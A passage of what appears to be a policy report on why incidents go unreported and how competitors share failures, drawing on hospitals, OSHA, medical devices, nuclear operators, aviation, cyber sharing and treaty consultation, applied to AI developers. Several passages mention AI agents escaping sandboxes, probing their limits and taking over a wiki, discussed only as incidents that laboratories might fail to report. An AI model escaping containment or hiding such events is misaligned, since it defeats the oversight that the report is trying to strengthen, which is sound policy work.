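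A follow-up memo from the HHS Office of Inspector General, *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012), examined whether hospitals reported events to the states as required. State rules required hospitals to report 35 of the events in the sample, but hospitals reported only three. Six of the other 32 contributed to a patient's death. The hospitals' own incident systems had recorded only one of the 32, so in nearly every case the hospital had no report that it could have sent to the state.

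The inspector general repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Of 266 harm events, hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the answers on the remaining 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

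The newer figure is much higher than 14%, but it also counts events that hospitals caught without a staff report. Hospitals found most of the 94 events by reviewing medical records and monitoring patients in real time. Much of the increase may therefore come from hospitals searching their own data, and staff may be no more likely to file a report than before.

The newer study also shows that hospitals sometimes fail to report events they know about. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 captured events to a state or a federal infection-tracking system, but they reported only five. Medicare can cut payments to hospitals that don't routinely report infections, so they had some financial incentive to comply. Confusion over the criteria probably explains part of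 the failure. One hospital didn't report an intestinal infection because it thought the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

Fifteen events are too few to give a reliable rate. If they were a simple random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The inspector general also counted an answer of "don't know" from a hospital as a failure to report.

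Clearer definitions should help with this kind of confusion. The inspector general recommended a common list of reportable events in 2012, and in 2025 was still recommending that agencies agree on what counts as harm. But staff can recognise an event and still not report it. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalisation, according to the title of a September 2025 report listed on the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* page. Staff are unlikely to have mistaken those falls for anything else.

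### Workplaces

Since January 2015, employers have had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 24 hours when a work injury causes an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. This trigger is far clearer than anything in SB 53. Even so, David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, estimated in *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016) that employers were not reporting "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries. He based the estimate partly on claims to workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees.

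The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018) repeats his figure. The auditors made no count of their own but cited one from Massachusetts, where state researchers compared employers' reports with the most serious amputations in workers' compensation records. Employers had reported 38 of the 120 amputations, or 32%.

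The best evidence comes from Michigan, where all 134 hospitals send records of work injuries to the state. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) matched these records with employers' reports by worker's name, employer, date and injury. *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman) later did the same for amputations.

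| Michigan, 2016–2018 | Hospital admissions | Amputations |
|---|---|---|
| Employers and hospitals both reported | 611 | 362 |
| Only employers reported | 649 | 213 |
| Only hospitals reported | 1,627 | 791 |
| All known cases | 2,887 | 1,366 |
| Share that employers reported | 43.6% | 42.1% |

The hospital records were incomplete too, since employers reported 213 cases that hospitals did not. A method called capture–recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Hospitals listed 1,153 amputations, and employers had reported 362 of those, or 31.4%. If employers reported the same share of all amputations, their 575 reports would put the total at about 1,831 (575 ÷ 0.314), which is 465 more than the two lists contain between them. Reilly and colleagues got the same estimate of 465 from a more elaborate model, with a margin of about 95 either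 way.

By this estimate, employers reported 31% of amputations. The simple calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. If a hospital visit makes an employer more likely to report an injury, the true total is higher than estimated and employers reported a smaller share of it.

Compliance varied with employer size and unionisation. Employers with at least 250 workers reported 68% of amputations, those with ten or fewer reported 18%, and unionised employers reported 93%. Michaels thought that many small and mid-sized firms did not know about the rule, which fits the difference by size. Some employers also reported hospital visits that the rule didn't cover, which suggests honest confusion. The Michigan researchers excluded 257 of these reports, including heart attacks and car crashes.

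Other employers knew the rule but, according to Michaels, didn't report because they thought staying silent would cost them little. The standard penalty was only $1,000 until March 2016, when OSHA raised it to $5,000 and let its area directors go up to $7,000. Even so, OSHA staff often failed to impose penalties. The auditors reviewed 21 deaths and severe injuries that employers had reported between two and 47 days after the event, and found that OSHA should have imposed a penalty in 17 of them but had not.

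Michigan employers reported 40% of amputations in 2016, 45% in 2017 and 42% in 2018, with no significant trend. Michigan runs its own enforcement, so this is not a clean test of the higher federal penalty. The figures do suggest that employers don't start complying merely because a rule has existed for a few years.

Workers may also hide injuries from their employers. When OSHA inspected employers' injury records between 2009 and 2012, it found violations at nearly half the sites. In interviews, workers' fear of reprisal and employers' disciplinary programmes emerged as the most important causes of under-reporting.

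Employers sometimes report an injury but misclassify it. For 2007 and 2008, a federal survey of employers produced an estimate of 210 work-related amputations in Massachusetts. Researchers who combined the survey with hospital and compensation records found 787, according to Monforton (2014). Employers had not classified 41% of the amputations in the survey as amputations, so a search for that category would have missed them.

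The clearest sign that enforcement helps comes from a different duty, the yearly injury summary that many workplaces must send to OSHA. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, used census data to estimate how many workplaces owed a summary, and found that employers had filed for 35% of them for 2016 and 46% for 2018. OSHA later tripled its reminder postcards, set up a national programme to identify employers that had not filed, and increased its citations from 95 in 2019 to 369 in 2022. GAO says these steps brought in more summaries but gives no new compliance rate, so the size of the effect is unclear.

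OSHA could look for missing summaries because they are due every year. It identified nearly 220,000 employers in 2019 that might not have filed. OSHA can't find unreported amputations this way, because it isn't expecting a report from any particular employer.

### Medical devices

For medical devices, the best recent evidence is about late reports. Manufacturers must normally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4.43 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, comparing the date each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

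Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time and 13.5% late, and the other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a figure of more than 1.2 million late reports, but this includes the ones without valid dates. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, and two-thirds of those arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event.

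Unlike the hospital and workplace studies, this one had no independent list of events, so it can't show how many events the manufacturers never reported. It also relies on the manufacturers' own dates, so a company that entered a later date than the true one would appear to have reported on time.

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers sent 54.8% of the late reports (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Becton Dickinson sent 25.2%, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%. These shares partly reflect how many reports each company files. Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. A single glucose monitor accounted for 7% of late reports, all of which reached the FDA in the month its manufacturer issued a recall.

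Everhart and colleagues could not tell why reports were late. Manufacturers might have been withholding bad news or taking time to check what happened. BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of two million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. If so, the inspection led to reports that the FDA might never have received otherwise, but those reports made BD's record look worse. OpenAI's record may look worse for the same reason after its own search of old data. A regulator that ranked companies by late reports alone would discourage such searches.

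The researchers recommended warning letters with follow-up enforcement, and a public list of manufacturers or devices with many late reports. They also wanted the FDA to look for problems in routine health records, so that it depends less on manufacturers.

### Which findings should carry over to AI?

The finding that half or more of events go unreported can't be applied directly to AI developers. The workplace figures cover many kinds of employers, including many small ones that had probably never heard of the rule. The few companies that train frontier models have lawyers who follow SB 53 closely, so Michigan's large employers, at 68%, are a fairer comparison. But laboratories still disagree about what counts as losing control of an agent, whereas an amputation is easy to recognize. Knowing the law should make AI developers' compliance better than the average employer's, but the unclear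 definition should make it worse, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

Failure to recognise an event as reportable is the cause of underreporting most likely to carry over to AI developers. OpenAI treated its agents' takeover of a German wiki as a matter for research publications, much as hospital staff dismissed some harms as expected side effects. The catheter cases suggest that this failure could become more frequent as the events become more common. If a laboratory's agents test the limits of their sandbox every day, its engineers may stop thinking of a successful escape as unusual. A list of concrete examples would help them, as would a rule that they report doubtful cases internally and let someone else classify them.

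The hospital results also suggest that staff at an AI laboratory may not report incidents to their managers. A fine on company A has little effect if its engineer closes the gap in the sandbox and never mentions it. She may be busy, or afraid of being blamed for the faulty setting. Confidential reporting, which aviation uses, can reduce that fear. AI developers can also log an agent's actions automatically and search the logs, much as hospitals search medical records, without waiting for someone to speak up. This only works if they keep the logs and know what to look for.

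Weak penalties are likely to be a problem in AI, as they are in workplaces. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is far above OSHA's $7,000, but the companies it covers are also far richer. OSHA's experience suggests that whether regulators impose the penalty matters at least as much as its size.

If one of six large laboratories reports badly, it could account for most of the missing incidents, just as three manufacturers accounted for most late device reports. But with so few developers, a regulator could inspect all six every year, which OSHA could never do with every employer in the country.

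The independent count is the hardest part to reproduce for AI. A worker who loses a finger goes to hospital and may claim compensation, so organisations other than the employer learn of the injury, but A's escape may appear only in A's own logs.

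## When have competitors shared their failures with one another?

American nuclear operators have told one another about their failures since 1979, and they let staff from other companies inspect their plants. Airline pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. Companies have been much less reliable in sending the US government data on cyberattacks, even though a law protects those that do. Three industries are too few to prove much, but legal protection seems to matter less than whether one company's accident hurts the others and whether anyone inspects the companies.

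### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. The utilities were motivated by the prospect that the public would hold all of them responsible for an accident at any one plant, which is what the book's title refers to. A utility executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) said that "we sink or swim together".

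Sharing was also easier because most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a utility that admitted a fault would not lose customers to its neighbour. Some utilities now compete and have kept sharing, but they were already used to sharing when the competition began.

Members must report their operating problems. INPO describes the process in a chapter it wrote for *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. For the most urgent class of event, a plant shares a first record with INPO and the other members within six working days of discovery. For less urgent events, it has about 30 days to share a first record or 90 days to share a complete one. Under the six-working-day deadline, laboratory A would have had until Friday 11 December to report its escape, and B could have read the report on a private website.

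INPO turns the reports that matter to other plants into warnings, which it grades at four levels. Warnings at the top two levels contain recommendations that every member must act on, and inspectors later check whether each member has done so. No known AI arrangement obliges one developer to act on a warning from another.

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says stations filed more than 2,000 entries a year, or 30 to 40 each, usually within 50 days of the event. In one case, a station found cylinder damage that could have stopped an emergency diesel generator from working, and other stations then inspected their own generators before any of them failed. A's warning about the sandbox would serve the same purpose. However, the number of entries doesn't show how complete the reports are.

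### Inspectors from other companies

INPO does not rely on reports alone. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied it as a possible model for the oil industry, and found that a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and a week or two writing up their findings. An inspector who runs a similar reactor knows what usually goes wrong with it and where the evidence would be, which makes a recurring fault hard to hide. (INPO now varies the size of the team with the plant's performance, and alternates its visits with reviews by an international association.)

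Each site gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president met alone with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40% to 50% a 2, and 10% to 15% a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the sites that had earned a 1.

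This put pressure on the people who could spend money on repairs. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," the executive told Claims Journal. Other chief executives could also offer to lend staff to a struggling plant, since its problems threatened them too.

Insurance gave utilities a financial reason to earn good grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, can see INPO's assessments and charges lower premiums for sites with the best ones. It also requires its policyholders to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. No utility has ever tried to qualify without belonging to INPO, and the insurer would probably immediately review the coverage of any utility that left.

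### How well did it work?

Peer pressure could be slow. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in December 1984, including employees asleep at work. INPO helped force out the utility's leaders only in 1988, after the NRC had ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's criticism had more effect because a regulator with legal powers backed it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that self-policing should supplement government oversight and never replace it.

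Plants improved a great deal. In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most reactors had no such shutdowns. These figures come from INPO, which has an interest in showing improvement, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from sharing. The system also did not catch everything. In 2002, after about two decades of inspecting plants, INPO had to warn its members about serious damage to the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio. It blamed the damage partly on the plant's neglect of safety.

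INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encouraged operators to be candid but meant the public missed some safety notices. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry in private. This was a small share of the roughly 90 notices the NRC issued each year, and plants' own reports to the regulator were public anyway. GAO still recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry. INPO argued that publishing its evaluations would make utilities defensive and less open with inspectors. Both were probably right, so an AI clearinghouse would do better to keep its detailed assessments private and let governments publish the general warnings.

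INPO does not let its members use this confidentiality to keep problems from the regulator. If it learns that a plant has not reported something that federal law requires it to report, it tells the plant's managers and then makes sure the NRC hears about it. Under an equivalent rule for A, a private body that found an unreported incident would have to make sure California got the report.

### The world association before and after Fukushima

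After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators outside the United States set up a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), but it had much less power over its members. WANO was founded in 1989, and every commercial nuclear operator belongs to it. In *Post-Fukushima WANO* (2011), George Felgate, then WANO's managing director, gave a frank account of its record less than five months after the accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan.

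WANO asked for only one event report per reactor per year, but about 30 of the world's roughly 440 reactors sent none. Felgate called them "silent units". American reactors were then sending INPO about 19 reports each per year, although INPO may have counted smaller events. WANO also aimed to review every station once every six years, but 21 stations had missed the target, some by several years. Members also made too little use of the reports they received. Of the most important events of 2010, 62% were directly related to experience that the industry already had on record.

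The quota of one report was low, but it let WANO see who had not reported, as yearly injury summaries do for OSHA. An AI regulator could ask every developer for a monthly log of escapes and near misses, or a signed statement that there were none. It would then notice if a developer submitted nothing, though a developer could still lie in the statement or meet a quota with a trivial report.

In October 2011, WANO's members agreed to a dozen changes, including reviews of each station every four years, reviews of company headquarters, a graded assessment of each station, and faster event reporting. Four months later, a worker's mistake cut off outside power to South Korea's Kori 1 reactor while it was shut for refuelling. A backup generator failed to start, and the reactor lost cooling for 19 minutes. Felgate (2012) recounts in *Post-Fukushima WANO* that the station manager hid the event from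 the regulator and from the company's head office. The company's leaders therefore could not have reported it to WANO.

WANO says it has made the changes. They took several years, and when EPRI Journal (2017) interviewed its chief executive, Peter Prozesky, he was still trying to get the regional centres to work to the same standard. More frequent reviews should make it harder to hide an event like the one at Kori for long, but the changes alone don't show how many events now go unreported.

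### Pilots, airlines and flight data

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The crash prompted the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), according to Flying's *ASRS*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a reporting programme in April 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA. FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that the handover would keep reporters anonymous and so bring in more information. Pilots had an obvious reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, whereas NASA could not punish them.

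NASA removes the names of people and companies before it publishes anything, and the FAA does not use the reports for discipline. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it normally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot filed a report within ten days. AOPA, a pilots' association, says in *NASA ASRS Reports* that crimes and accidents are not eligible for these protections. This limited immunity therefore rewards pilots who report near misses promptly, without excusing recklessness or taking anything away from accident victims.

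Individuals submit the reports, so A's engineer could use such a system even if A's managers had decided to say nothing. Neither the Frontier Model Forum's channel nor SAFE clearly allows this. She could report the faulty sandbox setting without saying where she worked.

Nobody checks whether pilots have reported everything to NASA. Because the reports are voluntary, their number also can't show how common a problem is. A rise might mean that pilots are making more mistakes, or just that they are more willing to report them.

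Automatic data can fill part of this gap. Airliners record speed, height, engine settings and much else on every flight, and many airlines analyse this data routinely instead of waiting for a crash. Suppose an airline's recorders show 50 landing approaches that were too fast, and its pilots reported 20 of them. The airline knows that 30 reports are missing and can ask why. A pilot who doesn't report an event can't remove it from the recorder, and air traffic controllers have their own radar record of the flight. Flight data is also recorded without anyone having to write it down, unlike the medical records that gave hospital inspectors a similar independent count.

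Since 2007, airlines have also pooled such data, with identifying details removed, through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it with the FAA. Analysts can see that planes from several airlines are getting terrain warnings on the same approach, even if each airline has had only one or two and thought little of them. Participation is voluntary and the airlines keep the original recordings, so analysts are much better able to find shared hazards than to catch an airline that withholds data.

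A's managers could make the same check as an airline by comparing what its engineers had reported with the connections to unlisted addresses in its agents' logs. But outsiders would probably have no equivalent of the radar record.

Flying has become far safer, but reporting does not account for all of the improvement. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling notes that there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and about four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold. Accidents per flight therefore fell by a factor of roughly 30 to 60. But 20 of the 36 years from 1955 to 1991 came before the FAA's reporting programme began, and jet engines, better navigation and better training all helped. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the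 ground, so even a drop in crashes of that kind could be due to the equipment, the reports or both.

### Sharing data on cyberattacks

Banking and other industries began setting up information sharing and analysis centres after a presidential directive in 1998. These centres are a weaker precedent than INPO or ASRS for reporting one's own failures, because members mostly share news of attacks on them, often anonymously.

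The government's scheme, Automated Indicator Sharing, sends technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses that hackers are using, directly from one organisation's computers to another's. CISA, the federal cyber defence agency, runs it under the 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits over sharing. An audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2022) reported that participation rose in 2019 and 2020. But CISA had made little progress on improving the quality of the information, which was not always good enough to identify or stop a threat, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

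The inspector general found in 2024 that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had dropped by 93%, as The Record reported. CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping participants. The number of indicators fell mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns, according to SC World's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*.

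The scheme had depended heavily on one contributor. Losing members could not have caused such a large drop in indicators unless those who left had supplied most of the data. Participation fell by 56%, so the average number of indicators per participant must have fallen by about 84%.

CISA's scheme for sharing cyber threat indicators still relies on one main contributor, although the contributor has changed. The number of indicators shared rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but the DHS Office of Inspector General found that a single private company supplied most of the increase. CISA had not finished its plans for the scheme's future when the inspector general reported in 2025. The law behind the scheme then lapsed for a time.

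An AI clearinghouse could also look healthy when most of its reports came from one member. OpenAI has published far more incidents than its rivals, so a clearinghouse that published only a yearly total might report a record in a year when five of six laboratories sent nothing. It should also publish how many members contributed. This would reveal little about any one company, but would show if the scheme depended on a single laboratory.

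Volume is also a poor measure of how useful the indicators are. Hackers can abandon an address within hours, and a company can't tell from a list of ten million addresses which ones threaten it. A single report on a damaged generator cylinder was more useful to a nuclear plant, because the plant had the same generator.

### Which of these conditions do AI developers have?

| | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Pilots and airlines | Automated Indicator Sharing | AI developers |
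|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from another member's accident | Severe | Considerable | Usually small | Partial |
| Outside inspection | About every two years | None for pilots' reports, but recorders provide a check | None | Occasional, mostly voluntary |
| Protection for those who report | Confidentiality | Removal of names, waived penalties | Legal immunity for sharing | Forum agreement, limited legal protection |
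| Usefulness of what members get back | High | High | Often low | Potentially high, with little public evidence |

One AI developer's accident can hurt the others, as the calls for a slowdown after the Hugging Face break-in showed. But California sued only OpenAI, and OpenAI's customers could easily move to a rival. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, had little to gain from a neighbour's embarrassment. AI developers may gain from a rival's small accidents even though they fear its large ones, so they have less reason than the utilities did to share information about the minor incidents that could help prevent a catastrophe.

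Those who report already have some protection, and bills in Congress would add more. But protection may not be enough to keep companies sharing, since most participants in Automated Indicator Sharing left during years when they were legally protected.

Sharing failures looks more promising in terms of its usefulness to AI laboratories, because they run similar agents, often with the same tools. Several of them made much the same mistake with their test environments in 2026. A frank report from one could help the others avoid a lot of trouble, as INPO's reports do for nuclear plant operators.

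AI developers are furthest behind the nuclear industry on inspection. METR and the UK AI Security Institute have examined developers' models and some internal records, but no team of outside engineers is known to visit every large laboratory regularly to look for unreported incidents. AI developers also have no known equivalent of the nuclear insurer, which can make a bad inspection costly. Copying INPO exactly would be difficult, because the logs that record an escape may also reveal how the laboratory trains its models. A laboratory would be reluctant to show them to an engineer on loan from a rival, and both the rival and antitrust lawyers would take an interest in what the engineer was allowed to see. Inspectors who don't work for a rival would avoid much of this problem, though they might know less about how agents fail.

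The organization that employs the inspectors should probably stay out of politics. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, because that would make it less credible. The American Petroleum Institute lobbies for oil companies and also writes their safety standards, and industry officials told the oil spill commission that these standards had fallen to a level that almost any company could already meet. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning will have to choose between these two approaches.

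The White House Accord's signatories have agreed to hire external auditors, who could do part of INPO's work. But the Accord's published terms don't call for the auditors to search for unreported incidents or warn other laboratories about what they find.

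## What have consultation clauses in treaties achieved?

Consultation clauses have usually brought governments together, but they have settled facts less often and changed conduct even less often. A 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet naval officers met every year to discuss dangerous encounters at sea has the best record. Clauses that a state has to invoke in a crisis have done worse. Russia stayed away when Ukraine called for consultations in 2014, and no state has ever formally invoked the consultation clause in the Outer Space Treaty. This record is relevant to the White House Accord because its signatories have promised to meet regularly.

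| Clause and case | Did anyone invoke it? | Did the other side come? | Did they establish the facts? | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | No need, since reviews are annual | Yes, even in bad years | Apparently often, in private | Yes, by American accounts |
| ABM Treaty, Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes, in 1983 | Yes | Yes, gradually | Yes, in 1989, under outside pressure |
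| Biological Weapons Convention, Cuba's complaint | Yes, in 1997 | Yes | Only in part | No sign of it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Russia's complaint | Yes, in 2022 | Yes | No agreed finding | No sign of it |
| Outer Space Treaty, anti-satellite tests | Never formally | n/a | Not through the clause | No, tests continued |
| Budapest Memorandum, Crimea | Yes, in 2014 | No | Not through the clause | No |
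| NATO's Article 4 | Nine times | Allies did; the source of the threat is not invited | Seldom the main issue | Allies' often, adversaries' rarely |

### The navies' annual review

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships sometimes bumped into one another, and their aircraft made threatening passes. The Incidents at Sea Agreement banned certain behaviour, such as simulated attacks on the other side's ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it also required the two sides to exchange information about incidents through naval attachés and to hold "annual meetings to review the implementation of the Agreement". Because the meetings were annual, neither navy had to make an accusation to get one.

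The first meeting led to a new rule protecting civilian ships. Both sides saw that the agreement would work better if it also covered them, and in May 1973 they signed a protocol promising not to simulate attacks on them either.

A harder test came in 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States alleged six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, dissuaded officials by arguing that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for the violations. The Americans went but declined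 the lavish outings of earlier years, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In 1983 the Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how their planes approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

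Lehman ran one of the two navies and had reason to praise the arrangement, and his quoted remarks include no figures. Winkler's book on the subject lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the American navy and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies, according to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*. The book runs to 2016, so that is about seven a year. Without a matching count for the years before 1972, the figure can't show how far incidents fell. The agreement introduced its rules and review meetings together, while relations were improving, so it is hard to say how much the meetings contributed.

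The reviews continued after the Cold War. In June 2016 the Americans used one to object to close passes by Russian ships and planes, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). The pandemic stopped the 2020 review, but the two navies met again the following year. SpaceWar's *US, Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea* reports a number of intercepts in the air and at sea before that meeting. Regular talks did not end the encounters, but an intercept can be safe, so this doesn't prove that the reviews had stopped working.

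### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. It set up a Standing Consultative Commission in which the two sides would "consider questions concerning compliance with the obligations assumed" and provide information "on a voluntary basis". The commission could not rule against either side. But neither had to rely on the other's honesty. NTI explains that each could watch the other with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and that the treaty prohibited interfering with these or deliberately hiding things from them.

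The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. According to Podvig and Woolf's *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019), the Americans raised the issue in the commission in 1983, and the Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

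Under questioning in the commission, Soviet representatives had to concede that the radar was poorly suited to tracking space objects. Three members of the US Congress visited the site in 1987 and found that its location and orientation conflicted with the treaty, although they largely agreed that it could not manage a missile defence. In August 1988, according to an American account in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a senior Soviet official said over a private lunch that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place.

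Agreement on the facts was not enough to get the radar dismantled. The American delegation to that month's treaty review had instructions to record the US position on the main disputes but "refrain from entering into negotiations", according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. The Soviets opened the review by offering to dismantle the radar or its equipment in return for concessions, according to Ifft's (1988) *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. The Americans held out for full dismantlement, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to it in September 1989, six years after the United States first raised the matter.

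By then, American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate might not approve START, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, while the radar stood. Stefanovich (2020), in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, thinks one of Moscow's main reasons for giving way was to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, since an American withdrawal would have allowed President Reagan's missile defence programme to go ahead. The commission helped both sides understand exactly what they disagreed about, but the pressure to settle came from what the Soviet Union stood to lose.

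Publicity had mixed effects. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that public accusations of Soviet cheating made it harder for the commission to do useful work in Reagan's first term. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, telling the Americans that he would have preferred confidential talks between officials, though he had an obvious interest in keeping a violation quiet. But Podvig and Woolf think the public visit by members of Congress moved the dispute forward.

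### Two complaints about biological weapons

Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) obliges states to "consult and cooperate in relation to any problems which might arise". Later conferences added a procedure that lets any member request a formal meeting, which must open within 60 days. States have used it twice. Cuba's meeting opened after 56 days in 1997, and Russia's opened after 58 days in 2022, although nobody presented a case until day 68.

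Cuba alleged that an American plane had released crop-eating insects while crossing the island on 21 October 1996. The United States said its pilot had only made smoke to show his position to a Cuban airliner below. According to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), Cuba complained to Washington in December, then to the United Nations, and in June 1997 asked for a formal meeting. The United States attended and responded to the allegation, but the two sides seem to have had only one day to argue their cases. Cuba asked for a way to investigate, but the United States objected and the meeting did not pursue the request.

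In a news report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the chairman, British diplomat Ian Soutar, said it was clear that the plane had crossed Cuba and that there was an infestation, but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between the two. After further observations from 12 states, he reported in December that the evidence allowed no "definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was technically complex and so much time had passed. The United States had not asked for an independent genetic analysis of the insects, and Cuba had not used a separate procedure for requesting a UN investigation.

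According to the BWC States Parties' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), some states considered that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult, while others thought it had left questions unresolved. Jean Pascal Zanders, who runs The Trench, calls the consultation a fairly successful piece of conflict management, because Cuba and the United States more or less agreed to disagree. That is a real benefit, but it did not settle where the insects came from.

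Russia's complaint, made during its war in Ukraine, concerned laboratories there that had received American support. Ukraine and the United States both attended the consultation and replied, and 89 member states took part. The BWC States Parties' *Final report* (2022) says only that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome. Eight other states gave Russia limited support, and more than five times as many rejected its allegations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*. Russia then asked the UN Security Council for an investigation. Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* reports that members found Russia's evidence unconvincing and voted against the proposal.

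Many of the documents that Russia presented as secret had been public for years. Think Global Health's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention's Contributions to Global Health Security* warns that states could abuse Article V to air political grievances. An AI developer could likewise demand consultations to embarrass a rival or learn about its research. Requiring complaints to identify a specific event and include some evidence would discourage this, although a sincere developer might have little evidence at first.

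### Anti-satellite tests

The consultation clause in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 grew out of Project West Ford, an American military experiment that scattered copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals. Astronomers feared the needles would spoil their observations, and after protests the United States agreed to consult before any similar experiments. Article IX of the treaty made this a general duty by requiring a state with "reason to believe" that its planned activity would cause "potentially harmful interference" with others to consult them before proceeding. Other states also "may request consultation".

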